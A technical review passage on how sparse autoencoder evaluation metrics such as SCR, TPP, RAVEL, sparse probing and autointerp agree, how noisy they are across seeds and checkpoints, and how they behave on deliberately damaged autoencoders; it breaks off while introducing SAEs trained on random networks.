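A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. In Chanin's version, the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768 must each reconstruct the activation on their own, and the training loss adds up the three reconstruction errors. The smallest dictionary has too few latents to cover every detail, so it has to learn general concepts. An ordinary SAE may split "mammal" into latents for pigs, dogs and whales, but the Matryoshka loss encourages keeping a general mammal latent as well.

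Choosing a design by reconstruction would have meant passing over Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on disentanglement. Their inner dictionaries must work on their own, which makes the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate. With fewer than 100 latents active, they ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction. With 40 to 200 active, they ranked first on five of SAEBench's eight metrics: feature absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues put the lead of hierarchical designs on SCR and absorption at 30–40%.

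This reversal differs from the disagreement in Baker and Li because reconstruction and disentanglement are different properties, so their metrics shouldn't be expected to rank autoencoders identically. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, a weak relation between them is evidence of discriminant validity. The reversal is a problem only for the common practice of treating good reconstruction with few active latents as a sign of general quality. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that researchers should report several metrics rather than combine them into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary.

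The agreement among the five metrics that favour Matryoshka SAEs also deserves some caution, because four of them rely on linear probes and could share a bias. RAVEL is more independent. In SAEBench, it trains a mask to choose which latents to copy from, for example, Tokyo to Paris, and then tests what the model itself writes about Paris. RAVEL's agreement with SCR and TPP on Matryoshka SAEs is therefore better evidence of a real advantage than the agreement between SCR and TPP.

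Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead when more than 200 latents were active, and on Pythia-160M they had no advantage on SCR. The rankings of other designs also changed with the metric. ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, were worst on loss recovered, but those with about 65,000 latents and more than 200 active did best of all designs when a sparse probe could use only one latent.

Metrics also disagree about whether a larger dictionary is better. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and autointerp generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR got worse for most. The best size may therefore depend on whether someone wants readable latents or wants to remove a concept cleanly.

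### Agreement across panels of four SAEs

Chanin measured agreement more systematically, using two panels of four SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. One panel contained very different SAEs: two Matryoshka SAEs and two of a simpler design called BatchTopK, with 50 or 100 latents active on average. The other contained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of nested dictionaries (one to four) sampled at each training step.

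For each panel, Chanin ranked the four SAEs by every metric and computed the rank correlation for every pair of metrics. With four SAEs, the formula is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 10

where d is the difference between an SAE's ranks on the two metrics. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. If one metric ranks the SAEs A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, A, B, D, the differences are 1, 1, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so ρ is 0.4.

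Chanin included only metrics whose spread across SAEs was at least as large as their jitter between checkpoints. In the panel of very different SAEs, 30 metrics passed, and the average correlation between them was +0.44. In the panel of similar SAEs, 17 passed, and the average was +0.08, close to the zero expected of unrelated metrics. Chanin concludes that SAEBench ranks SAEs reliably only when they are obviously different. Most papers, however, compare a new design with a close relative.

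Some of the conflicts were between versions of the same metric that used different numbers of latents. In the panel of similar SAEs, sparse probing with one latent correlated at −0.4 with sparse probing with ten. SCR with 100 latents ablated correlated negatively with SCR with 2, 10 and 500 ablated.

Individual correlations like these mean little, however, because four SAEs can be ranked in only 24 orders, and ρ can take only 11 values. Nine of the 24 orders give a ρ of −0.4 or lower, so if one metric ranked the SAEs at random, a correlation that low would occur 37.5% of the time.

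Thirty metrics make 435 pairs, but averaging over them helps less than it might seem to, because every pair is compared on the same four SAEs. If one SAE trained badly, many metrics could agree just because their scores all reflect that failure. SCR, TPP and sparse probing also each count as a separate metric at each number of ablated latents, so closely related scores can raise the average.

The average also mixes all the intended properties. Campbell and Fiske would check whether two disentanglement metrics agree more with each other than with a reconstruction metric, which cannot be determined from the +0.44 average. The panel of very different SAEs includes both Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which SAEBench ranked in opposite orders on reconstruction and disentanglement. The average can be moderately positive even when metrics conflict systematically in this way.

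The low figure for similar SAEs could also arise with excellent metrics, because if the four SAEs are equally good, any ranking of them reflects only noise. The four variants did differ in some way, since measures of reconstruction error put them in the same order in each of three training runs, but they may have differed very little in disentanglement. Chanin's result is a reason to distrust small differences between similar SAEs, but it does not show that the metrics would disagree about a large difference.

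### A possible conflict over feature absorption

Two metrics for feature absorption may also conflict. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one does. The original metric, which Chanin and colleagues proposed in 2024, counts a case only if ablating the specific latent affects the model's performance on a spelling task. Karvonen and colleagues dropped that requirement because ablation has no effect in later layers, once the model has moved the information to another position in the text.

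SAEBench instead trains a probe for the first letter and adds up how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. The absorption score for a word is the share of this total that comes from latents other than the main one. If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 and a latent for the word "short" contributes 3, the score is 0.75. A latent can contribute heavily to the score even if the model never uses it to spell.

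In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, the blogger kubadvorak tried both approaches on a different property, whether a word is capitalised. A version of the projection metric that counted cases where a single other latent dominated found absorption in 12% of 130 cases on Gemma-2-2B SAEs, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation metric found none in 727 candidate words on that model and none in 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B. It did find some absorption for spelling at the same layer of the 9B model, so it could detect absorption there.

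This evidence is thin because it comes from one personal blog and one well-sampled property, the confidence intervals for the 12% and 3% overlap, and the projection score was not SAEBench's default. The result is still consistent with the metrics' designs, since the projection metric measures which latents carry the information and the ablation metric measures which ones the model uses.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "absorption", but with a nearly opposite meaning: the collapse of a general concept and its special cases into one shared direction. An SAE whose only fruit latent fires on every apple, banana and pear would show complete absorption in this sense but none in the original sense, because the general latent never fails to fire on a fruit.

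## Repeated runs: how much of a difference is noise

Noise from three sources can affect a comparison between two SAEs. Metrics use randomly drawn texts and probes trained on them, so scoring the same SAE twice gives slightly different numbers. Training starts from random weights, so a second run with the same settings produces a different SAE. An SAE keeps changing as it trains, so its score depends on which checkpoint (saved copy) researchers use. They can measure the noise from each source by varying it while holding the other two fixed.

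### Rerunning a metric on one autoencoder

Chanin ran each metric with five random seeds on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise from the metric. In the table, s is the standard deviation of the five scores, and the coefficient of variation is s divided by their average. The last column is the smallest difference between the scores of two single runs that noise alone would rarely produce.

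| Metric | Average | s | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 ablated | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 ablated | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

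Sae-probes is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5, which probably explains its small spread.

The coefficient of variation can mislead because it depends on how far the average is from zero. TPP has the same s in both rows, but its coefficient is 39% in one and 2.8% in the other. Guessing also gives an accuracy of about 0.5, so the sparse-probing score of 0.722 is only about 0.22 above guessing. As a share of that 0.22, s is about 4%, which is close to SCR's figure.

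The smallest reliable difference is more useful. Suppose that two SAEs have the same true score and a researcher runs the metric once on each. If each run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. With σ known exactly, 95% of such differences would be smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. Chanin had to estimate σ from five runs, so a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom applies, and 2.776 replaces 1.96:

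smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Suppose one SAE has an autointerp score of 0.839 and another has 0.850. The gap of 0.011 is smaller than the threshold of 3.93 × 0.004, or about 0.016, so these two runs show neither that the second SAE is better nor that the two are equal. For TPP with ten latents ablated, the threshold is larger than the average score, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scores zero.

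Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula is

threshold = t × s × √(2/S)

where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives about 2.3 s for three runs and 1.5 s for five. Chanin's text gives 1.6 s and 1.0 s, which do not follow from the formula and would lead researchers to accept differences too easily. In the autointerp example, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 0.009, so a gap of 0.011 would count.

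Chanin's comparison of a smaller and a larger SAE, from the previous section, shows how much averaging can help. With 50 latents ablated, the smaller SAE was ahead by 0.061 on SCR and 0.044 on TPP. One run of each SAE would have established neither difference, because the thresholds for single runs are about 0.063 on SCR and 0.083 on TPP. But these scores are averages over five runs, which lowers both thresholds to about 0.03, and both differences exceed that.

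These thresholds are only rough guides. With five runs, the true σ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times s. The value of s also varied across the four SAEs Chanin tested. With ten latents ablated, it ranged from 0.005 to 0.009 for SCR and from 0.003 to 0.015 for TPP, so a threshold from one SAE may be far off for another.

### Stable averages and unstable latents

Scores for individual latents can vary erratically between runs even when the average is steady. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the autointerp procedure five times on about 250 latents from each of two models. Each time, they drew ten texts at random from the 100 that made a latent fire most strongly, and a language model wrote a new description from those ten.

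Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. In the detection test, a language model uses a latent's description to judge which texts make the latent fire. The test's reliability was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. The ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

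A measure's correlation with another measure cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a single latent's detection score on Pythia could have a correlation of at most about 0.42 with any other measure. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses these scores to choose which latents to study.

Noise matters less when comparing whole SAEs, because noise in the scores of individual latents largely cancels out in an average. Chanin's autointerp score averages 1,000 latents, and its s is only 0.004. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices in the scoring procedure cause more variance than the design of the SAE, but much of that variance is in the scores of single latents. Changing the source of the texts, however, can move the average too. On Pythia, the average score on another test, simulation, ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four text collections, so scores from papers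 that used different collections aren't directly comparable.

### Retraining the autoencoder

Rerunning a metric on the same SAE cannot show whether a second training run would produce a similar one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. Many reappeared in nearly every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

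The unstable latents fired less often, and removing them worsened reconstruction only slightly. Reconstruction scores should therefore vary little between seeds, but a metric that depends on a few selected latents could vary much more.

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) covers 15 SAEs trained on the same astronomy model, each scored on how well an intervention along one of its directions recovers an effect. Changing only the training seed moved this score by up to 18.4 percentage points. Two of the 15 SAEs beat a simpler method that uses the difference between average activations, so a researcher who had trained only one of those two would have concluded that SAEs work better.

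Two SAEs can also have similar scores but different latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million tokens (words or word fragments) with reference SAEs trained on 500 million in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. TPP and sparse-probing scores stayed close to the reference, but for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2.2% of latents closely matched a latent in the reference. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also found that reconstruction can appear to have converged while latents from different seeds are barely more alike than those in random dictionaries.

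Some apparent effects of training data may be noise. As the data for one of Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs grew from 5 to 25, 50 and 500 million tokens, its autointerp score went from 0.703 to 0.704, 0.715 and 0.712. These scores span 0.012, which is less than Chanin's threshold of 0.016, although that threshold comes from a different SAE. At another sparsity setting, the score rose from 0.696 to 0.734, which the metric's own noise probably doesn't explain.

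### Separating real differences from seeds and checkpoints

Chanin computed a signal-to-noise ratio for each metric on the panel of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs. The signal is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores. The noise is the typical fluctuation between checkpoints of one run, after subtracting the overall training trend. A ratio of 1 means the four SAEs' average scores differ only about as much as one SAE's score fluctuates during training.

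The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with up to 20 latents ablated, 1.8 for autointerp, and below 2 for TPP with ten latents ablated. Autointerp had less reseed noise than SCR, but its ratio was lower because the four SAEs had similar autointerp scores.

Chanin trained each of these SAEs only once, however, so differences due to the training seed count as signal. The panel of four similar Matryoshka variants avoids this problem. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds and scored nine checkpoints of every run, which gives 108 scores per metric. Their variance has three parts:

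- **Variant:** the variance between the four variants' averages.
- **Seed:** the variance between runs of the same variant, averaged over the variants.
- **Checkpoint:** the variance between checkpoints of the same run, averaged over the runs.

Here is an invented example with two variants, two seeds and two checkpoints per run:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.74, 0.76 | 0.73 |
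| Variant B | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.79 | 0.76 |

The variance is 0.000225 between variants, 0.0004 between seeds and 0.0001 between checkpoints, or 31%, 55% and 14% of the total. Variant B is better on average, but a researcher who trained A from seed 2 and B from seed 1 would get run averages of 0.75 and 0.74 and conclude that A is better.

Chanin's results for some of the real metrics were:

| Metric | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
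|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL disentangle score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Autointerp | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 ablated | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 ablated | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

Even pure noise gives a variant share above zero, so Chanin simulated 5,000 panels of random scores. The variant share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand of them. Only 7 of the 34 real metrics had a variant share above 20%: three measures of reconstruction, the fraction of latents that ever fire, sae-probes with one or five latents, and RAVEL's disentangle score. No version of SCR or TPP exceeded 20%.

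The simulation is too lenient because it treats all 108 scores as independent, even though the nine checkpoints from each run share a seed. An F-test on the averages of the 12 runs avoids this problem by dividing three times the variant share by the seed share. For RAVEL, the ratio is 3 × 0.25 / 0.26, or about 2.9, which is below the 4.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. Sae-probes passes comfortably with either one or five latents. The shares are also too strict in one way, because checkpoint variance includes real improvement during training.

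Chanin also checked which variant scored highest on each seed. For nine of the 34 metrics, including SCR and TPP with ten latents ablated, the winner was different on each of the three seeds. If the winners were random, all three would differ with probability 4/4 × 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, or on about 13 metrics. Nine other metrics had the same winner on every seed, which is more informative because chance would give about two. Several of those nine are closely related measures of reconstruction, so they are not nine separate pieces of evidence.

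### When noise looks like a conflict

Two valid metrics can appear to conflict if their noise is large compared with the real difference between two SAEs. Suppose SAE A is truly better than SAE B on both metrics, and each true gap equals one standard deviation of the difference between single runs. B then scores better on each metric 16% of the time. If the metrics' noise is independent, they disagree in about 27% of comparisons (2 × 0.16 × 0.84). If the true gaps are twice as large, the rate falls to about 4%.

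Noise is unlikely to explain the conflict between SCR and TPP, because Baker and Li's 95% intervals exclude zero in opposite directions. If the two SAEs were equal and the metrics' noise were independent, this would happen with probability 2 × 0.025 × 0.025, or about once in 800 comparisons. It would be rarer still if one SAE were better on both metrics. Retraining might change which SAE is better, but variation between training runs cannot explain this conflict, because both metrics scored the same two checkpoints.

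Repeated runs also can't reveal an error in a metric that is the same in every run. On all three seeds of the Matryoshka panel, the variant that sampled two nested dictionaries per training step scored highest on sae-probes with five latents, while the variant that sampled one scored highest on TPP with 500 latents ablated. Training more seeds is therefore unlikely to settle which variant is better.

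## Tests where the right order is known: checkpoints and damaged autoencoders

Researchers can check for errors that repeat in every run by scoring SAEs whose correct order they already know. They have compared early and late checkpoints of one training run, and deliberately damaged copies of SAEs with the trained originals.

Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because a metric that ranks a ruined SAE above the original is wrong about that pair, while many poor metrics could rank the pair correctly. The test also depends on the assumed order being correct. A ruined SAE is clearly worse than the original, but a later checkpoint may be better than an earlier one only at reconstruction.

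### Scores during training

Karvonen and colleagues used checkpoints as a sanity check when they introduced the automated SCR and TPP metrics in 2024. They trained six TopK and six ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 200 million tokens and scored them at 0%, 1%, 10%, 31% and 100% of training. Both scores rose on average. SCR reached 85% of its final value by 10% of training. TPP reached 80% of its final value by 10% of training for the TopK SAEs and by 31% for the ReLU SAEs. SAEBench extended the runs to 500 million tokens and found that many metrics made most of their gains by 50 million tokens and improved slowly afterwards.

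Chanin trained for longer and measured more often. The panel of two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs ran for 1.5 billion tokens, with 28 checkpoints each. Chanin then fitted a straight line to each metric's scores from 100 million tokens onwards. The slopes for TPP, in score per billion tokens, were:

| Latents ablated | BatchTopK, 50 active | BatchTopK, 100 active | Matryoshka, 50 active | Matryoshka, 100 active |
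|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.057 | +0.048 | +0.025 | +0.054 |
| 10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | +0.025 | +0.039 |
| 20 | −0.017 | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.007 |
| 50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.021 | −0.021 |
| 100 | −0.046 | −0.056 | −0.028 | −0.029 |
| 500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.046 |

TPP rose in all four SAEs with ten or fewer latents ablated. With 50 or more ablated, both TPP and SCR fell in all four. With ten ablated, SCR fell in the two BatchTopK SAEs (slopes of −0.065 and −0.033) but not in the Matryoshka SAEs.

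Noise probably doesn't explain most of these declines. The standard error of a slope is

standard error = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where s is the metric's noise and t is a checkpoint's position in billions of tokens. For the 24 checkpoints from 100 million tokens onwards, the square root is about 1.94. If s is 0.021, as it was for TPP with 50 latents ablated on a different SAE, the standard error is about 0.011. The two Matryoshka slopes of −0.021 are then only about two standard errors below zero. With 500 ablated, s is 0.010 and every TPP slope is at least five standard errors below zero. Both BatchTopK declines on SCR with ten ablated are also far outside the noise.

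In the same runs, scores for reconstruction, sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp improved throughout, as did RAVEL's overall score. In the shorter runs of the four similar Matryoshka variants, Chanin also saw TPP change direction and SCR decline when many latents were ablated.

### An early rise and a later fall

The 2024 and 2026 results cover mostly different stretches of training, so they conflict less than they appear to. Karvonen and colleagues' five checkpoints fall at 0, 2, 20, 62 and 200 million tokens, and only the last comes after the point where Chanin's fitted lines begin. Even at the steepest of the SCR slopes with ten latents ablated, the score would fall by only 0.0065 between 100 and 200 million tokens, less than the noise in a single run.

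An SAE's SCR score could start at 0, reach 0.26 at 20 million tokens, peak at 0.30 at 100 million, and then fall by 0.065 per billion tokens to end at about 0.21. Researchers could then correctly report that SCR rises during training if they stopped at 200 million tokens, or that it falls if they started at 100 million.

The two studies also used different layers and SAE designs, and the 2024 scores came from the version that uses a language model as judge. So scores may only rise for some SAEs and only fall for others. Plotting both metrics from the first checkpoint to the last, on the same SAEs with the same settings, would show whether both trends occur in a single run.

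With 500 latents ablated, the slopes show that an SAE trained for 100 million tokens can score higher than the same SAE after 1.5 billion, which is a problem for anyone using SCR or TPP to decide how long to train. Chanin argues that these declines imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The slopes do not show this, because they leave out the untrained SAE and everything else before 100 million tokens. In the imagined run, the final SAE still scores 0.21 more than the untrained one, and the decline would have to continue for another 3.2 billion tokens to cancel the early gain.

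Karvonen and colleagues (2024) report the one known case of an untrained SAE doing relatively well, a randomly initialised ReLU SAE scored on TPP without the language model judge. They attribute the score to dense firing. About 9,000 of the SAE's roughly 18,400 latents were active at once, although the model's activations have only 2,304 dimensions. Having about half the latents active is what one would expect from random directions with no sparsity limit. Once training made the firing sparser, scores with and without the judge began to agree. This problem should not affect SAEs that allow only 50 or 100 active latents.

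### Whether a falling score is an error

A decline during training counts against a metric only if the SAE is not getting worse at what the metric measures. Longer training might split a general concept into several narrower latents, so that ablating ten of them removes less of the concept. As with larger dictionaries, splitting should affect Matryoshka SAEs less. Consistent with this, SCR with ten latents ablated fell only in the BatchTopK SAEs, so the drop may reflect a real change in those SAEs.

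Some evidence goes against this explanation. If concepts in general were splitting, sparse probing with one latent should get worse, but it improved in all four SAEs. However, the probing tasks include professions, languages and news topics but not gender, which is half of what SCR tests. Splitting also explains the TPP results poorly. It should do the most harm when few latents are ablated, but TPP rose at those settings.

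A different problem may affect TPP when many latents are ablated. If a profession depends on 20 latents, a list of 500 must include many that it doesn't depend on. As those latents become more specialised, ablating them may do more damage to the other professions' probes. This spillover would then grow while the targeted accuracy drop stayed the same. Plotting the two separately over training would test this. Karvonen and colleagues also found that differences between SAE designs were consistent from 5 to 50 ablated latents but not at 500, which they consider too many for a person to analyse.

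The number of ablated latents matters for the conflict Baker and Li found, because they averaged over runs with 2, 5, 10 and 20 latents ablated. Across those settings, TPP rose in 15 of 16 cases on Chanin's panel, while SCR fell every time in both BatchTopK SAEs, the designs most similar to Baker and Li's. If later checkpoints are better, this evidence favours TPP over SCR in Baker and Li's comparison, and therefore supports the baseline SAE. However, the evidence comes from a much larger model than theirs, and splitting could still explain the SCR declines.

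### Damaging an autoencoder on purpose

Comparing an SAE with damaged versions of itself gives a known order without assuming that more training is better. Chanin made two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE that has about 16,000 latents, around 125 of which fire at a time.

In one damaged autoencoder, Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents. Each latent still fires on the same texts, but it now adds another latent's direction. In the other, Chanin replaced the trained weights with random ones and used a single firing threshold to keep about 125 latents active. Without this threshold, a metric could have detected the damage just from a change in how many latents fire.

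Each score below is an average over three runs. Chanin used fewer datasets than usual to save computing time, so the scores are comparable only within the table.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
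| SCR, 10 ablated | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 ablated | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder had no detectable effect on sparse probing, sae-probes or autointerp, while RAVEL and SCR scores collapsed. TPP also fell, by 0.042, but this drop is not statistically significant because the standard deviation over the three original runs was 0.029. A test with 500 latents ablated would be more informative, because this SAE's usual TPP score at that setting is 0.400, with a standard deviation of only 0.006.

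All six averages fell with random weights. This result is also relevant to whether untrained SAEs score higher than trained ones, because an SAE with random weights and sparse firing is much like an untrained one. With ten latents ablated, the random SAE's SCR score was about zero, compared with 0.208 for the trained SAE.

### Which parts of the autoencoder each metric uses

Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp use only the latents' activity, which the encoder computes, so shuffling the decoder can't change their scores except through noise.

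SCR and TPP also use the decoder, both to choose latents and to ablate them. For example, the activation for "She works as a nurse" is (3, 2), and in the three-latent SAE from earlier, the nurse latent fires at 2.8 along (1, 0) and the woman latent fires at 1.9 along (0, 1). If the two latents swap decoder directions, their activity doesn't change, so a probe that uses only the woman latent still identifies women correctly. But ablating the woman latent now subtracts 1.9 from the first number instead of the second, leaving (1.1, 2), which removes most of the profession signal and none of the gender signal.

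SCR would also wrongly ablate the nurse latent first. With the gender probe and average activities used earlier, the nurse latent's attribution rises from 0.02 to 0.2, while the woman latent's falls from 1.6 to 0.16. Reconstruction error also reveals the swap, rising from 0.05 to 1.85 on this sentence.

RAVEL depends even more on the decoder. SAEBench adds the reconstruction error back for SCR and TPP, but Karvonen and colleagues leave this step out of RAVEL because it slightly lowered the scores. The model therefore has to continue from the whole damaged reconstruction, which helps explain why RAVEL's overall score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. This drop shows that the score does not depend on the encoder alone, although Chanin groups it with the encoder-only metrics when discussing training.

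RAVEL's overall score is the average of a cause score, for changing the intended fact, and an isolation score, for leaving the other facts unchanged. On the larger Gemma Scope SAE, those were 0.676 and 0.736, averaging 0.706. Each varied by almost 0.02 between runs, but their average varied by only 0.001, so the two must have moved in opposite directions. When an intervention changed the country more reliably, it also disturbed the language more. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding side effects should look at isolation separately and average it over several runs.

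With random weights, even the encoder-only metrics fell, but not to the level of guessing. Sparse probing still reached 0.744, where guessing gives about 0.5. A random SAE therefore gets 0.244 of the original SAE's 0.358 advantage over guessing, or about two thirds. The model's activations contain a lot of information about professions and topics, and almost any direction captures some of it. Among 16,000 random latents, the best five are bound to correlate noticeably with a label. Chanin warns that a reader who sees only the 0.744 could easily mistake random weights for a weak but meaningful SAE.

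Autointerp scores also have a high baseline. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues give the judge 14 texts for each latent, of which four make the latent fire and ten are random. If none of the random texts makes it fire, a judge that always answers "no" is right on 10 of the 14, or 71%. The random SAE scored 0.694, which is about what such a judge would score.

### The recommended metrics and the decoder

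Chanin recommends that researchers avoid SCR and TPP, and report sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerp, RAVEL and reconstruction metrics. But SCR clearly detected a defect that three of the recommended metrics cannot detect.

This is less of a contradiction than it seems. Almost any metric that uses the decoder would detect that every direction was wrong, so SCR's success does not show that it is accurate enough to rank two good SAEs. The decline in its scores during training remains a separate concern. Together, the recommended metrics also test the decoder, because RAVEL and reconstruction error both depend on it.

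The gap is larger outside Gemma-2-2B. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only for that model because its prompts and entities are hard-coded. On any other model, dropping SCR and TPP leaves reconstruction as the only recommended check on the decoder, and reconstruction does not test whether concepts are separate. The feature absorption metric uses decoder directions and labelled concepts, but it measures only one kind of defect.

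Decoder errors less severe than shuffling are plausible in a published SAE. For example, a latent could fire on exactly the texts about women while its decoder direction also contained some of the signal for "nurse". It would get a perfect sparse probing score, but ablating it would still damage the profession probe. Encoder-only metrics are therefore good evidence that latents detect concepts, but not that the latents can be used to remove or edit those concepts. A researcher who only wants to flag texts about a topic may not need the decoder, whereas removing gender from a classifier requires it.

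### Small differences between good autoencoders

A metric that detects complete damage may still miss the much smaller differences between two working SAEs. As a harder test, a researcher could shuffle only 1%, 5% or 20% of the decoder's directions and find the smallest share that a metric reliably detects. In the full SAEBench setup, this SAE's SCR score with ten latents ablated is 0.287, and two single runs must differ by about 0.035 to be distinguishable. If the score falls in proportion to the damage, SCR would detect the shuffle only once it affected roughly 12% of the directions. RAVEL is less noisy and falls by about 0.41 under complete damage, so on the same assumption it would detect a shuffle of only about 3%. The true figures could be quite different, since damage to a few important latents may matter more than damage to many others.

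Even this test would cover only one kind of defect. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept each decoder direction close to its random starting point and trained the rest of the SAE. This SAE scored 0.728 on RAVEL, and a fully trained one scored 0.720. RAVEL can detect directions that do not match their latents, but it did not favour freely learned directions over constrained ones. But the constraint still let each direction move a fair way towards a real concept, so the correct order of these two SAEs is less certain than it is for a shuffled decoder.

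## Automated interpretability scores on untrained networks and against interventions

Researchers have tested the autointerp score, SAEBench's measure of interpretability, on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing that an SAE could reveal. They have also tested whether ablating or amplifying latents that look meaningful from their activity changes the model's output. The results depend on how the score is computed.

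### From a latent to a score

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use these steps:

1. Run web text through the model and record how strongly each latent in a random sample fires.
2. For each latent, collect the texts that make it fire most strongly. Add others drawn at random, with a higher chance for texts on which it fires more strongly.
3. Mark the words on which the latent fires, show the texts to a language model, and ask for a short description.
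4. Give this description to a language model that acts as judge, along with a shuffled set of new, unmarked texts. Ask which texts make the latent fire.
5. Use the share of correct answers as the latent's score. The SAE's score is the average over latents.

Suppose a latent fires on mentions of nurses and its description is "hospital staff". Four of the 14 test texts make the latent fire, and ten are random texts that don't. The judge answers "yes" to three of the four and to one of the ten. It is right on 3 + 9 = 12 of the 14 texts, so the score is 0.857.

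The general formula is

score = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

where p is the share of test texts that make the latent fire, h is the share of those that the judge identifies, and f is the share of the other texts that it wrongly picks. Here h is 0.75 and f is 0.10. The same judge gets a different score if only the mix of texts changes:

| Test set | Firing | Not firing | This judge | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
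|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4 | 10 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 50 | 50 | 0.825 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 12 | 2 | 0.771 | 0.143 | 0.857 |

With the mix Gerasimov and colleagues report, a judge that always answers "yes" would score higher than one that uses the description. They also say they follow SAEBench's defaults, so the reported mix may be a mistake.

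Firing examples are far rarer in real text than in any of these test sets. If the nurse latent fires on one text in 1,000, it fires on 100 out of 100,000 texts. The judge would find 75 of them and wrongly pick 9,990 others, so fewer than 1% of its picks would be right. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) addresses part of this problem by defining the score as accuracy on a stated population of texts. That makes scores easier to interpret, but a judge that always answers "no" would be 99.9% accurate on the population above.

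The score also depends on the choice of non-firing texts. "Hospital staff" is too broad for a latent that fires only on nurses, but random web texts rarely mention doctors or paramedics, so the mistake has little effect on the score. If all ten non-firing texts were about other hospital workers, the judge might pick eight of them, and the score would fall to 5/14, or 0.357.

Judges are also more accurate when the examples activate a latent strongly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), a judge had to spot the text that didn't belong with the others. Accuracy was up to 20% higher when the other texts came from the top tenth of the latent's activity than when they came from the bottom tenth.

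Broad descriptions are common even when people write them. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 latents, and 82% of the 722 shared a label with at least one other. Some of this repetition is harmless, because the 101 latents come from 18 layers of two models and the same concept can recur across layers.

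McCann proposes testing each description against the latents that fire on the most similar texts. The judge would compare a text that makes only the described latent fire with one that makes only its neighbour fire. A description that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet run this test.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs in the usual way, on the ordinary model and on four altered versions:

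- **Step 0:** the model's original starting weights, before any training.
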